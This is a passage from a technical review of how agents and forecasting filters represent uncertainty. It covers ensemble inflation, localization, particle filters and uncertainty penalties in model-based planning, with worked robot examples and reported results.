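| Minimizing KL(p‖q) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The usual method therefore makes the robot overconfident about each position but underconfident about the gap. The determinant measures the overall volume of the belief, which is too small with the usual method and too large with the reverse. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that if the exact belief has correlations, no approximation without them can match both the individual variances and the determinant.

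Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that the usual method, which treats variables as independent, understates the uncertainty of a Gaussian belief whenever its variables are correlated. An approximation that can represent the correlations avoids this error. The effect could be small in latent world models, because training shapes the latent variables as well as the approximation and could make those variables nearly uncorrelated. The theorem gives a reason to expect overly narrow beliefs but does not measure them in any trained agent.

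### When a plan exploits the model's errors

A planner looks for actions with high predicted reward, so it tends to choose those whose value the model overestimates, as in the optimizer's curse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies a stricter form of this problem, in which the model ranks one policy above another when the real ranking is the reverse. It calls such a model exploitable. It proves that in finite problems where the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or values them all equally. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not remove the problem.

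Many of these reversals may be too small to matter, so the same work also bounds their size. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is γ, and the model's probability for any event after one step is wrong by at most δ. With H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter, a reversal can exceed ε on both sides only if

ε < H(H − 1) / (H − 1 + 1/δ).

With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.83 out of a maximum total reward of 10 when γ = 0.9, and about 50 out of 100 when γ = 0.99. The same one-step error can therefore be minor in a short plan and serious in a long one. The bound doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty estimates, so a model with accurate estimates could still rank two policies wrongly.

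In *How Hard Is It to Confuse a World Model?*, Radji and Maillard (2025) looked for the smallest change to a trained model that would make a poor route through a simulated maze look better than the best one. The altered model predicted that the agent could pass through a wall, but most of its other predictions barely changed. A model can therefore fit nearly all the data and still be wrong about a wall that affects which route is best. Models with more training were harder to confuse, with the search taking 165 steps after 100 rounds of training and 1,506 after 500.

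Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, saw no clear sign that a stronger optimizer finds more of these errors, though in theory it should. In two simulated navigation tasks, a robot had to reach goals without touching hazards, using a model trained on old recordings. One planner improved a sampled plan by repeatedly solving a simplified version of the problem. The others only sampled plans, but drew up to 128 times as many when planning 10 steps ahead and up to 234 times as many at 30 steps. Every planner's predicted return exceeded its actual return by about 2.

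| Planning horizon | Excess of predicted over received return, range across planners |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2.05 to 2.19 |
| 20 steps | 2.20 to 2.44 |
| 30 steps | 2.41 to 2.56 |

At 30 steps, the stronger optimizer's excess was only 0.02 to 0.05 larger than the others', a difference that could be chance. Younger attributes the shared optimism to the value estimate, which was deliberately trained to aim above the average outcome in the recordings. The model gave no uncertainty estimate for its predicted return, so the experiment can show disappointment but not overconfidence.

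The same model predicted danger fairly reliably. When a plan met the learned safety condition with some margin, a violation soon followed in about 1 in 2,500 steps, compared with 1 in 33 when the plan failed the condition. Between 93 and 98 percent of violations came after a plan that had failed it. In these tasks, most accidents happened when the planner could not find a plan that the model rated as safe, rather than when the model wrongly rated a plan as safe.

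### Penalizing uncertain predictions

An agent that plans from old recordings cannot try an action to see whether the prediction was right. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, therefore steer it away from uncertain predictions. MOPO subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the predicted reward, and MOReL discourages the agent from entering states where the networks disagree. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, use a penalty of the first kind for an agent that learns by imitation:

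penalized reward = predicted reward − α × disagreement.

If the disagreement is always too small by the same factor, a larger α corrects for it. In the published robot model, the required factor grew from 6.6 for one step to 42 over 368 steps, so no single α would be right for both short and long plans. A penalty also cannot help where the networks all make the same mistake.

Experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that such penalties help only a little. The table shows regret averaged over four sets of tasks, and each column gives the share of recordings that show an action other than the default. In the 0.5 percent column, every method also had the same 300 extra recordings of actions missing from the data.

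| Method | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no penalty | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| One model, penalty for spread among its rollouts | 0.462 | 0.276 | 0.146 |
| Ten models, lower bound on predicted value | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| CURE | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

The penalty based on one model's own rollouts did slightly worse than no penalty, and running ten models gave at most a small gain. The methods also differ in how they choose among actions, so the penalty may not explain every difference in their results. Kim and colleagues' method, CURE, measures the model's error on held-out recordings instead of relying on disagreement, and rates a decision as less reliable when the recordings contain few examples of the actions involved. In the block-pushing task, the decisions it rated as reliable had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

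Disagreement was also a poor guide to which data to collect. With 300 new recordings, choosing actions that were missing from the data reduced regret to 0.30. Choosing the actions the model was most uncertain about gave a regret of 0.38, no better than recording more of the robot's usual behaviour. These experiments measure lost reward, not calibration, but they fit the idea that networks can agree where they have no data.

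A penalty can also prevent the agent from improving its model. Chen and colleagues point out that if a cautious policy collects all the new data, the agent rarely visits the regions where its model is poor. They therefore add a second policy for exploration, which controls 150 of the 500 steps in a full training episode and looks for uncertain states from which the main policy can still recover. Only the main policy acts after training.

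### How weather forecasters represent model error

Forecasters have the same problem with physics-based models, which can only approximate processes such as clouds and turbulence. One response is to perturb the model at random. In 1998, ECMWF began multiplying the changes its model computes for these processes by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. Each forecast in the ensemble uses different factors, so the forecasts diverge even if they start from the same weather.

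A robot could do the same with its predicted stopping distance. If the model predicts 20 centimetres, these factors would give distances between 10 and 30 centimetres, but the robot needs 60 on a wet floor. Random perturbations represent only the kinds and sizes of error that their designer allows for.

Forecasters also pool ensembles from different models, often built by different weather centres. In 2008, Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller studied pooling with a toy model in which they could set each ensemble's skill and overconfidence. Pooling could beat the best single model, but only when the single models were overconfident. In that case, adding even a poor model could improve the pool.

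Suppose tomorrow's temperature has an unpredictable part with variance 0.5, and each of two models adds an independent error with variance 0.5. Each model has a large ensemble that represents only the unpredictable part.

| Forecast | Stated variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Either model alone | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Two models pooled | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ten such models pooled | 0.95 | 0.55 |

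Pooling two models widens the forecast because their centres differ, and reduces the error because their mistakes partly cancel. If the models had no errors of their own, their ensembles would already be correct, and pooling would change neither the width nor the error. A pool of ten models is too wide because the differences between models reflect the error of a single model, while the average of ten is much more accurate.

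The gain depends on the models making different mistakes. Five networks with the same design, trained on the same recordings, are less likely to do this than models from different weather centres, and networks that share 89 percent of their parameters are less likely still. A network trained on another robot's recordings from wet floors would add more than a sixth network trained on the robot's own recordings.

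## Can inflation restore the missing uncertainty?

Forecasters usually widen an ensemble that is too narrow, which they call inflation. A suitable inflation factor makes the average spread match the average error, and it often keeps a filter from diverging. But inflation adds no information about the world, so it cannot show which ensembles are too narrow by chance or which parts of the state are missing uncertainty.

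### Three ways to widen an ensemble

Multiplicative inflation stretches every member away from the ensemble mean x̄ by a factor λ:

xᵢ → x̄ + λ(xᵢ − x̄).

Inflation leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the spread by λ and the variance by λ². Some papers report λ and others λ², so a factor of 1.05 can refer to either the spread or the variance.

Additive inflation gives each member its own random push qᵢ, drawn from a distribution with mean 0 and variance Q:

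xᵢ → xᵢ + qᵢ.

On average, this raises the variance by Q.

Relaxation moves the spread part of the way back to its value before the update. If σ_before and σ_after are the spreads on either side of the update, the filter stretches the members until their spread is

(1 − a)σ_after + aσ_before,

where a lies between 0 and 1.

The five-member filter from earlier has an average estimated variance of 0.445 but a mean squared error of 0.63. To match the error, its variance must grow by a factor of about 1.42 and its spread by 1.19. Additive noise with a standard deviation of 4.3 centimetres or relaxation with a = 0.38 would have the same effect on average.

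The three methods differ when no reading gives information about part of the state. Multiplicative inflation widens the spread of that part anyway, while relaxation leaves it alone if the update did not change it. Relaxation also cannot raise the spread above its value before the update. For the crate hidden behind the pillar, chance correlations cut the stated standard deviation from 10 to 6 centimetres, while the typical error rose to 12. Even full relaxation returns the standard deviation only to 10.

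Matching the average variance only partly restores a safety margin. For a target risk of 1 percent, the factor of 1.19 widens the robot's average margin from about 15.5 to 18.5 centimetres. The actual risk would be 1 percent if every five-member ensemble had the average variance. Because the variance differs between ensembles, the risk averaged over those that a square-root filter might draw is about 2.6 percent, compared with 4 percent before inflation. The factor widens all ensembles by the same proportion, so the narrowest fifth accounts for about three quarters of the remaining risk.

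### Before or after the update?

Inflating the ensemble after an update changes only its spread, while inflating it before the update also raises the gain, so the new reading moves the mean further. The table shows the effect of each on the five-member filter, with prior variance and noise variance equal to 1.

| Factor applied to the variance | Average stated variance after update | Mean squared error |
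|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 1.42, after the update | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1.42, before the update | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 2.25, before the update | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 5, before the update | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Inflating the spread by a moderate factor before the update makes the estimate slightly more accurate, because the gain is too small on average without inflation. Raanes and colleagues consider this more principled than inflating afterward, since the sampling error originates in the prior. But the update then removes part of the added spread, so the factor must be 2.25, rather than the 1.42 needed after the update, for the spread to match the filter's actual error.

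Over many cycles, inflating before each update and inflating afterwards produce increasingly similar gains, because spread added after one update passes through the forecast and raises the next gain. If the model is linear and has no noise, the two orders differ only in whether the filter also inflates its first prior, and the effect of that on the gains fades as readings accumulate. With a variance factor of 2, a crate that never moves and P = R = 1, the second gain is 0.57 if the filter inflates before each update and 0.50 if it inflates afterwards, and the 0.57 then falls towards 0.50 in later cycles. The belief used for planning still differs, because a robot that inflates only before each update plans with the narrower version.

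Some filters need no inflation. Raanes and colleagues advise against it, except perhaps at the start, for a square-root filter with a linear model and more members than variables, because the sampling error fades by itself. Jiang and colleagues argue that whenever the sensor is linear, inflation is a pragmatic safeguard and not a mathematical necessity. Inflating a forecast covariance that is right on average does make it wrong, but it can still improve the belief after the update. The five-member filter has a linear sensor and a forecast variance that is right on average, yet its updated variance is too small without inflation.

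### Choosing the factor

The simplest method is to try many inflation factors and keep the one with the smallest error. This takes a lot of computing. In one study of a 40-variable model, searching over inflation factors, ensemble sizes and localization settings took about 50,000 experiments. The method also requires the true state, which a robot's engineers know only in a simulator or a test building. And as Dirkson and Buehner warned, tuning the spread to match the error can hide a different fault.

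Adaptive schemes estimate the factor while the filter runs, by comparing the size of its misses with the size it predicted. Let δ be the difference between a reading and the ensemble's prediction of it. Ignoring a small correction for ensemble size, δ² should average P̂ + R if the stated variance P̂ is right. If the variance is too small by a factor β, the average is βP̂ + R instead, which suggests the estimate

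β = (average δ² − R) / P̂.

Suppose the robot states a variance of 0.5 for a crate, the camera noise has a variance of 1, and the squared misses average 2. Then β is 2, and the robot should double its variance. A single reading is far too noisy to estimate β. For example, a miss of 0.5 would give β = −1.5, which is meaningless because a variance can't be negative.

Adaptive schemes therefore pool many readings. In 2007, the atmospheric scientist Jeffrey Anderson proposed treating the inflation factor as an unknown and updating a belief about it with each new observation. His 2009 version gives every state variable a separate factor. Raanes and colleagues tested a related scheme in which each new estimate gets a weight of about one in a thousand, so the factor changes slowly. They also recommend a distribution for the factor that excludes negative values. Like the robot's test on held-out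 readings, these schemes cannot distinguish a belief that is too narrow from a camera that is noisier than specified.

### A filter with sampling error built in

Bocquet (2011), in *Ensemble Kalman filtering without the intrinsic need for inflation*, changed the prior instead. An ordinary ensemble filter treats the sample mean and covariance as exact. Bocquet's finite-size filter averages over all the means and covariances that could have produced the ensemble, weighting each by how well it fits the members.

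For a single crate, the average is a Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its centre is the ensemble mean and its squared scale is (1 + 1/n)P̂. With five members, the probability that the crate lies more than three sample standard deviations from the mean is about 5 percent under this distribution, compared with 0.3 percent under the Gaussian that an ordinary filter uses.

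With many variables, the filter writes the state as x̄ + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄) and looks for the weights w that best balance the forecast against the readings. An ordinary filter penalizes a move away from the forecast by

½(n − 1)|w|²,

and the finite-size filter by

½n log(1 + 1/n + |w|²).

The logarithm grows much more slowly for large moves, so a surprising reading can pull the estimate further. The term 1/n represents the uncertainty of the ensemble mean. Raanes and colleagues showed that this prior is equivalent to a mixture of Gaussians that differ only in their inflation factor. In effect, the filter sets a new factor after each set of readings, without manual tuning. This suits Hodyss and colleagues' finding that a small ensemble's error is largest when the reading is far from the forecast.

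Bocquet tested the filter with a perfect model, so that sampling error was the main problem. On a chaotic model with three variables, the filter with three to nine ensemble members did slightly worse than an ordinary filter with the best inflation factor when readings were frequent. It did significantly better when readings were less frequent and the nonlinearity mattered more.

On the 40-variable Lorenz 96 model, the ordinary filter needed inflation at every ensemble size. The finite-size filter was stable without inflation when the ensemble had about 15 or more members, but its error was up to 30 percent larger than that of the ordinary filter with tuned inflation. A variant without the 1/n term slightly outperformed the tuned filter on Lorenz 96, but it diverged on the three-variable model when the ensemble had six or fewer members and readings were frequent. With fewer than 15 members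 on Lorenz 96, both finite-size versions diverged because the ensemble missed some of the directions in which errors grew.

### How much does adaptation gain?

The finite-size filter assumes its model is correct, so Raanes and colleagues combined it with an adaptive scheme. Their hybrid multiplies the variance by two factors, a volatile one for sampling error and a slowly changing one for model error. In the main test, the true system had 36 large-scale variables and 360 small, fast ones. The filter's model contained only the large-scale variables, with a linear correction for the missing ones.

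The hybrid was slightly more accurate than the existing adaptive schemes in nearly every setting. It roughly matched a filter with a fixed factor chosen for each setting from 40 candidates, and sometimes beat it very slightly. Except in the most extreme settings, all the adaptive schemes did better than a fixed factor 0.1 above the best one. In a test with the three-variable model, the hybrid's relative advantage disappeared once the ensemble had more than three members.

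Raanes and colleagues conclude that more elaborate ways of estimating a single inflation factor are unlikely to improve results significantly. They suggest that the main benefit of inflation may be to prevent divergence, for which an approximate factor is good enough. An engineer can thus avoid hand tuning with little loss of accuracy. However, the experiments mainly measured the error of the mean, and a planner that sets safety margins also needs the spread to be right.

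Inflation had much less effect in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, which used nonlinear sensors. They ran the 150-landmark robot simulation 1,000 times with variance factors of 1, 1.05 and 1.1, and the three error curves nearly coincided. The same happened on Lorenz 96 with 50 ensemble members, where each reading was the square of a variable. Their method, CAR-EnKF, recomputes the effect of the gain at the updated mean and allows for extra uncertainty where the sensor is nonlinear. The table compares it with conventional filters using a factor of 1.05.

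| Test | Reduction in error from recomputing alone | Reduction from the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with 150 landmarks | about 20% | about 50% |
| Lorenz 96, perturbed readings | about 99% | about 99.5% |
| Lorenz 96, square-root filter | about 90% | about 99.9% |

The reductions were smaller when the sensors were noisier. The small inflation factors tested could not fix the problem, but larger ones might. Multiplying the variance by 1.1 increases the standard deviation by only about 5 percent. In the example with 50 visible crates and one hidden crate, the hidden crate's variance would have to be 4.4 times as large to match its error.

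### Inflation inside a learning agent

*Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (Ozan, Nóvoa and colleagues, 2025) used an inflated ensemble filter as the state estimator for an agent that learns to control the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of chaotic waves in flame fronts and liquid films. The agent controls eight actuators and must bring the flow to rest with little effort. In the standard set-up, four sensors provide readings every ten time steps, with 10 percent noise.

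The agent repeats a loop of four steps:

1. Run 50 members through an approximate model of the flow, using the agent's own actions, until a reading arrives.
2. Update each member with a separately perturbed copy of the reading.
3. Stretch the members away from their mean by a factor of 1.02.
4. Feed the ensemble mean to the policy, a neural network that chooses the next action, and apply this action to the real flow and to every member.

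The policy chooses a new action at every time step, including those between readings. During training, the agent stores the means, actions and estimated rewards, and uses them to improve the policy.

The comparison agent, which had no model or state estimator, needed at least eight sensors to calm the flow, even with noise-free readings at every step. With noise of 10 percent or more, its training deteriorated badly even with sensors at all 64 grid points. The agent with the filter succeeded with three noisy sensors, and its total reward was close to that of the comparison agent with 64 perfect ones. It did about equally well with a simplified physical model and with a neural network trained on simulated data. Raising the ensemble from 10 to 50 members improved the average reward by about 50 percent, while going from 50 to 100 added only about 5 percent.

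These results show that an ensemble filter can support a learning agent, but not how much the inflation contributes. Ozan and colleagues never varied the inflation factor on its own. They raised it to 1.05 only in the most chaotic setting, where they also increased the ensemble to 200 members. They also do not report a spread-error ratio. Even a factor of 1.02 has a large effect because it compounds. Without control, a small error in this flow grows about 2.7-fold in 500 time steps. With a reading every ten steps, the filter inflates the ensemble 50 times in that period. Inflation alone therefore widens the ensemble by a factor of 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7, which is about as much as the chaos does.

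The policy also never receives the ensemble's spread, so two ensembles with the same mean lead to the same action, even if one is ten times wider. Inflation helps the filter by keeping its gain high enough, but the agent still cannot act more cautiously or seek a better reading when it is unsure. This may matter little in a task close to linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, where the best action depends only on the mean. A robot moving past a crate would also need the spread to decide how much clearance to leave.

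### What stretching cannot repair

Stretching an ensemble cannot restore spread in directions where it has none. Yang and DelSole (2009), in *The diffuse ensemble filter*, propose a filter that treats the uncertainty in those directions as infinite instead of zero. Its gain there is 1, so it replaces its forecast with the readings.

This change prevented small ensembles from collapsing on Lorenz 96. It was less accurate than a filter with both inflation and localization when the model was perfect, but more accurate than a square-root filter with inflation when the model was imperfect. The method requires readings that cover every missing direction, so it cannot help with a crate behind a pillar. Additive noise can also introduce new directions, but an ensemble of 20 members still spans at most 19 at a time.

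Stretching does nothing for a collapsed particle filter either, because its particles are identical and have no deviations to stretch. Adding noise separates the particles, but only around a poor estimate. In the example with 160 crates, that estimate was less accurate than the prior belief.

Using a single inflation factor for the whole state overstates uncertainty where readings are scarce. Suppose the robot stretches the spread of its members by a factor of 1.02 at every camera reading, and no reading affects its belief about the crate behind the pillar. The standard deviation for that crate's position grows from 10 to 72 centimetres in 100 readings and reaches 5 metres after about 200, although nobody has touched the crate. At that width, the probability dilution described earlier can make a planner drive straight at the crate's most likely position. Relaxation avoids this growth, and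 a separate factor for each variable can too.

Inflation can also hide a fault in the model or the sensor. Suppose the camera always places a crate 10 centimetres too far out, and the prior and noise variances are both 1 square decimetre. The average squared miss is then 3 instead of 2, so an adaptive scheme doubles the prior variance. This raises the gain from 0.5 to 0.67 and the systematic error after one update from 5 to 6.7 centimetres. When Raanes and colleagues gave the filter's model the wrong driving force, they found that adaptive inflation was poorly suited to bias. The errors were generally well above the spread for every adaptive scheme.

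Bocquet notes that it is hard in practice to separate the inflation needed for sampling error from the inflation needed for model error. Simple problems allow a rough check. With 20 members and one crate, correcting for sampling error requires a variance factor of only about 1.08. If an adaptive scheme settles at 2, most of the discrepancy must come from something other than sampling error, and an engineer should look for that cause before accepting the factor.

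### The cost of too much inflation

An agent that inflates too much forgets what it has learned. When a crate never moves, exact inference becomes more precise with every reading. If the robot stretches its ensemble by a factor of 1.02 before each reading, and the camera noise is 10 centimetres, its gain never falls below about 0.039. Apart from sampling error, its stated standard deviation levels off at 2 centimetres and its actual error at 1.4 centimetres. Exact inference reaches an error of 1.4 centimetres after about 50 readings.

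In return, the robot adapts faster when somebody pushes the crate. Its estimate moves halfway to the crate's new position in 18 readings, however long the robot has been watching. To get that far, an exact filter whose model assumes that crates never move needs about as many new readings as it had taken before the push. The factor is therefore useful if people move crates, though it wastes data if they don't.

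If its belief is too wide, the robot leaves larger margins, so it may reject a safe gap, and it may spend time on looks it does not need. In the bandit simulations by Phan and colleagues, an overly wide belief also lowered the agent's reward.

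## When can localization be carried over to an agent's belief?

Forecasters usually combine inflation with localization, which lets each observation update only the parts of the state judged to be related to it. Localization prevents much of the loss of spread that inflation would otherwise have to replace. It suits the atmosphere because distant regions are nearly independent over short periods. Designers can use localization on an agent's belief if they know which parts of the state are unrelated and the agent's decisions do not depend on the weak relations that localization removes.

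### Two ways to localize an ensemble

An ensemble Kalman filter can multiply the sample covariance of two variables by a factor that falls towards zero with the distance d between them. Bach and colleagues give a common choice,

exp(−d²/ℓ²),

where the designer picks the length ℓ. The right ℓ depends on the ensemble size, on how far real correlations reach, and on the time between updates, since information travels further in a longer gap.

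Alternatively, the filter can update each region of the state separately, using only observations in or near that region. Each update is then a small calculation that a separate processor can handle.

Suppose crate B stands 1 metre from crate A, and crate C stands 10 metres from A. People often push A and B together, so their positions have a true correlation of 0.6, while C is unrelated to both. An ensemble of 20 members gives the right correlation for A and B but, by chance, a correlation of 0.3 for A and C. The camera reads only A, all variances are 1 with positions measured in the usual units of 10 centimetres, and ℓ is 2 metres.

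| Crate | True correlation with A | Sample correlation with A | Localization factor | Gain without localization | Gain with localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

If the camera places A 20 centimetres further out than predicted, the filter without localization also moves C by 3 centimetres, without justification. It lowers C's stated variance to 0.955, while the actual mean squared error rises to 1.045, leaving aside the small error of the ensemble mean. Localization keeps C in place, but it also moves B by 4.7 centimetres instead of 6, which raises B's expected squared error from 0.82 to 0.83. Weakening the true correlation therefore does little harm here.

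The benefit of localization grows with the number of readings. In the earlier example with 50 visible crates, chance correlations removed two thirds of the hidden crate's variance. If the filter sets all covariances between different crates to zero, the hidden crate keeps its full variance. Updating each visible crate becomes a one-crate problem, where only the small bias from the concave update formula remains.

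Localization also lets the update move the ensemble in directions that stretching cannot reach. Twenty members span only 19 directions, but the localized covariance matrix for 51 crates has some variance in all 51.

Distance matters only because it predicts which correlations are small. For Gaussian samples with variances of 1 and a true correlation ρ, the factor that minimizes the expected squared error of the covariance estimate is

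ρ² / [ρ² + (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1)].

With 20 members, this is 0.83 for a correlation of 0.6, 0.42 for a correlation of 0.2, and zero for unrelated variables. But ρ is unknown, and estimating it from the same 20 members would reintroduce the sampling noise. Distance provides information about ρ that does not come from the ensemble.

### Is high dimension the reason particle filters do worse?

Ensemble Kalman filters with 50 to a few hundred members work well in weather models with hundreds of millions of variables, where a particle filter with that few particles would collapse. In *What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us about particle filters*, Morzfeld, Hodyss and Snyder (2015) argue that high dimension alone does not explain the difference, because ensemble Kalman filters with few members also fail in high dimensions unless they are localized.

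They treat the ensemble Kalman filter as a particle filter. Each updated member is a random draw from a known distribution, so they can calculate the weight that would correct it towards the exact belief. In high dimensions these weights collapse, even when a localized filter's estimates are accurate. This happens because a weight combines the errors in all the variables, so many small errors make the weights differ hugely, while the mean squared error averages over the variables and stays small.

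A simplified case shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose the ensemble is centred correctly, but its variance is too large by a factor 1 + β in each of m independent directions. The effective sample size then shrinks by a factor of

[(1 + β)/√(1 + 2β)]^m.

With β = 0.1, this factor is 1.5 for 100 directions, 63 for 1,000, and about 10¹⁸ for 10,000. But in all three cases, the mean of 50 members has an expected squared error only 2 percent above that of exact inference.

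Morzfeld and colleagues also simulated problems with 5 to 500 independent variables, using 50 members or particles. In high dimensions, the ensemble filter without localization had a large error, and so did the "optimal" particle filter, which uses the new observation to move its particles. When the ensemble filter set all covariances between different variables to zero, its error was almost the same as that of an algorithm with no sampling error. Inflation made no significant difference.

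A fair comparison would localize both filters. In the earlier example with 160 crates, 1,000 particles collapsed when each had to fit all the readings at once. If a separate particle filter handled each crate, the effective sample size per crate would be about 670, regardless of the number of crates.

Localization is easy when variables are independent, but Morzfeld and colleagues do not claim to have proved that it would make particle filters effective for real weather. Each local problem must still be small enough to avoid collapse. They also say that localizing the weights is useful only if local errors matter more than global ones. A forecaster who checks temperatures station by station can accept this condition, but a planner may not be able to if its success depends on several variables at once.

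### Local particle filters

Rebeschini and van Handel (2013), in *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?*, analyse a simple method for variables that do affect their neighbours. Their block particle filter repeats three steps:

1. Run every particle through the transition model.
2. Divide the state into fixed blocks, and weight the particles separately in each block, using only that block's observations.
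3. Resample each block separately and join the pieces into complete particles.

A new particle can combine the left half of one old particle with the right half of another, so no single old particle has to fit all the readings. With ten blocks and 20 different pieces for each, about 10¹³ combinations are possible.

Let J be a group of variables within one block. The theorem bounds the filter's typical error for any quantity that depends only on J and lies between −1 and 1. The bound is

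C |J| [exp(−aD) + exp(bk)/√N].

Here |J| is the number of variables in the group, D is the group's distance from the edge of the block, k is the number of variables in the largest block, and N is the number of particles. The constants C, a and b do not depend on the total number of variables or on how long the filter has run.

The term exp(−aD) bounds the bias from cutting links between blocks, and the other term bounds the sampling error. Adding particles does not reduce the bias. Larger blocks do, because they put most variables further from an edge, but the sampling error grows exponentially with block size. The best block size therefore grows only with the logarithm of N. In a one-dimensional chain of variables, going from 1,000 particles to a million roughly doubles the best block length.

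Near the edges of a block, the error bound stays large no matter how many particles the filter uses. Rebeschini and van Handel leave open whether a local filter can achieve a small error everywhere. They call their result a proof of concept, though the method worked quite well in simple simulations even when every block contained a single variable.

The theorem also requires enough randomness in the transition model. From any state, each variable must be able to reach any other value in one step, with a probability density above a threshold. Below some level of randomness, local interactions can create correlations across the whole system, and localization is then no longer justified. A crate that never moves violates the condition, so the theorem does not cover a robot's belief about stationary crates.

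Joining the pieces causes another problem. When two regions resample independently, the two halves of a new particle may not match at the boundary. In an ocean model, the resulting jump in water level could set off waves that do not exist in the real ocean.

In *A localized particle filter for geophysical data assimilation*, Crisan and Fausti (2025) let neighbouring regions overlap. Each region also uses observations from outside it, which have less influence the farther away they are. Where two regions overlap, the filter blends their versions of each particle, shifting gradually from one to the other.

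Blending can itself make a belief too narrow. If the two versions are independent draws with the same variance, their average has half that variance. Blending also suits smooth fields better than objects. If one version has a crate flush with the wall and the other has it sticking out by 30 centimetres, their average has it sticking out by 15 centimetres, a position that may have almost no probability under the robot's belief.

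Crisan and Fausti tested their localized filter on a simulated layer of shallow water with about 49,000 variables, using 50 particles and observing only the water's height. With suitable settings, it performed about as well as an unlocalized particle filter and ran substantially faster. Both filters introduced the observations in small steps and perturbed copied particles, and the unlocalized one could also remain stable. The comparison therefore shows that localization did little harm, but is weaker evidence that it prevents collapse. They leave the theory of the error from joining regions to future work.

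In *Generative Model Proposal based Particle Filtering for Data Assimilation*, Nagda, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to move particles towards the new observation, then calculate weights region by region. On chaotic test systems, their localized version stayed accurate as the number of variables grew, while unlocalized particle filters degenerated. *Two Localization Strategies for Sequential MCMC Data Assimilation* (2026) applies localization to another family of sampling methods, and *A Structurally Localized Ensemble Kalman Filtering Approach* (2026) applies it to ensemble filters. Potthast, Walter and Rhodin (2019) described a local particle filter within an operational weather forecasting framework.

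### What plays the part of distance for an agent?

To use localization, an agent needs a source of information other than its current ensemble to tell it which parts of its state are unrelated. Physical distance can provide this if the robot knows its own position and different people move the crates. Localization is then well justified, because a push may shift a crate and its neighbour but is unlikely to affect one at the far end of the corridor.

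By contrast, when a robot builds a map while estimating its own position, any error in that position carries over to every landmark it sees. If it thinks it is 10 centimetres further along the corridor than it is, it shifts them all by 10 centimetres. Suppose the robot's position has an error variance of 1, and each measurement of a landmark adds an independent error with variance 0.25. The errors of any two landmarks then have a correlation of 0.8, however far apart the landmarks are.

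Localizing this map by distance would discard useful information. If the robot later learned the exact position of one landmark, exact inference would reduce the variance of a distant landmark from 1.25 to 0.45, but the localized filter would leave it at 1.25. The localized belief would also overstate the uncertainty about the gap between the two landmarks, with a standard deviation of 16 centimetres instead of 7.

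FastSLAM, a mapping method that Montemerlo, Thrun, Koller and Wegbreit published in 2002, avoids this problem. Each of its particles contains a possible path of the robot and a separate small Kalman filter for each landmark. Once the path is fixed, the landmarks' errors are independent if each measurement concerns one known landmark. The method tracks the landmarks separately but keeps the correlation between them, because the particles still represent the uncertainty about the path.

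Many agents can also factor their belief by object, keeping one small belief for each crate, person or door. This is exact if the objects start out independent, move independently, and affect separate observations. A single observation of two objects can break the independence. Suppose a sensor reports that exactly one of the two gaps from the earlier example is blocked. Each gap is still blocked with probability one half, so the factored belief still gives a 25 percent chance that both are blocked, even though the report rules that out. Bach and colleagues describe a related difficulty in weather forecasting, where localization is not straightforward for observations that sum over a wide area.

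Planning researchers have studied factored beliefs since the 1990s. In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, Boyen and Koller (1998) replace the belief after every step with a product of independent beliefs about groups of variables. They prove that the approximate belief's expected divergence from the exact belief is at most ε/γ, where ε is the error that each replacement adds and γ measures how quickly random transitions erase the influence of past states. If the objects never move at random, γ is zero and the bound is useless. Similarly, the theorem about block particle filters does not cover stationary crates.

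Choosing localization factors by hand can also make a belief inconsistent. Suppose a designer treats crates A and B as related, and B and C as related, giving each pair a factor of 1, but treats A and C as unrelated, with a factor of 0. If all three crates' positions are perfectly correlated in the ensemble, each with a variance of 1, the localized matrix gives A − B + C a variance of −1. Factors computed from exp(−d²/ℓ²) with ordinary distances cannot cause this.

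The entries of a learned world model's latent vector usually have no useful distance between them. The 17th entry need not be more closely related to the 18th than to the 400th, because a designer can reorder the entries, and the network's connections to match, without changing any prediction. Localizing by position in the vector would therefore be a guess.

The ensemble could instead keep only correlations that look too large to be chance. With 20 members, a threshold of 0.46 removes about 96 percent of chance correlations, but it also removes a true correlation of 0.3 about 78 percent of the time. Thousands of stored samples would give more precise estimates, but they would help only if the correlations stayed similar from one situation to the next.

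Morzfeld and colleagues, Crisan and Fausti, and Nagda and colleagues all judge their filters by how well the filters estimate a state. None of these experiments includes an agent that acts on the localized belief, so they do not show whether localization improves an agent's decisions.

### When a removed dependence hides a joint risk

Suppose a robot with a low battery can reach its next charger by two routes. Each is blocked with probability 10 percent, and the same delivery always blocks both, so the robot gets stuck with probability 10 percent. If the robot's belief treats the routes as independent, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. With three such routes, the estimate would be 0.1 percent, although the true risk would still be 10 percent.

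This can reverse a decision. If getting stuck has a penalty of 100 and charging before departure has a penalty of 3, the robot should charge first, because leaving at once has an expected penalty of 10. With the factored belief, the expected penalty of leaving at once appears to be 1, so the robot leaves without charging.

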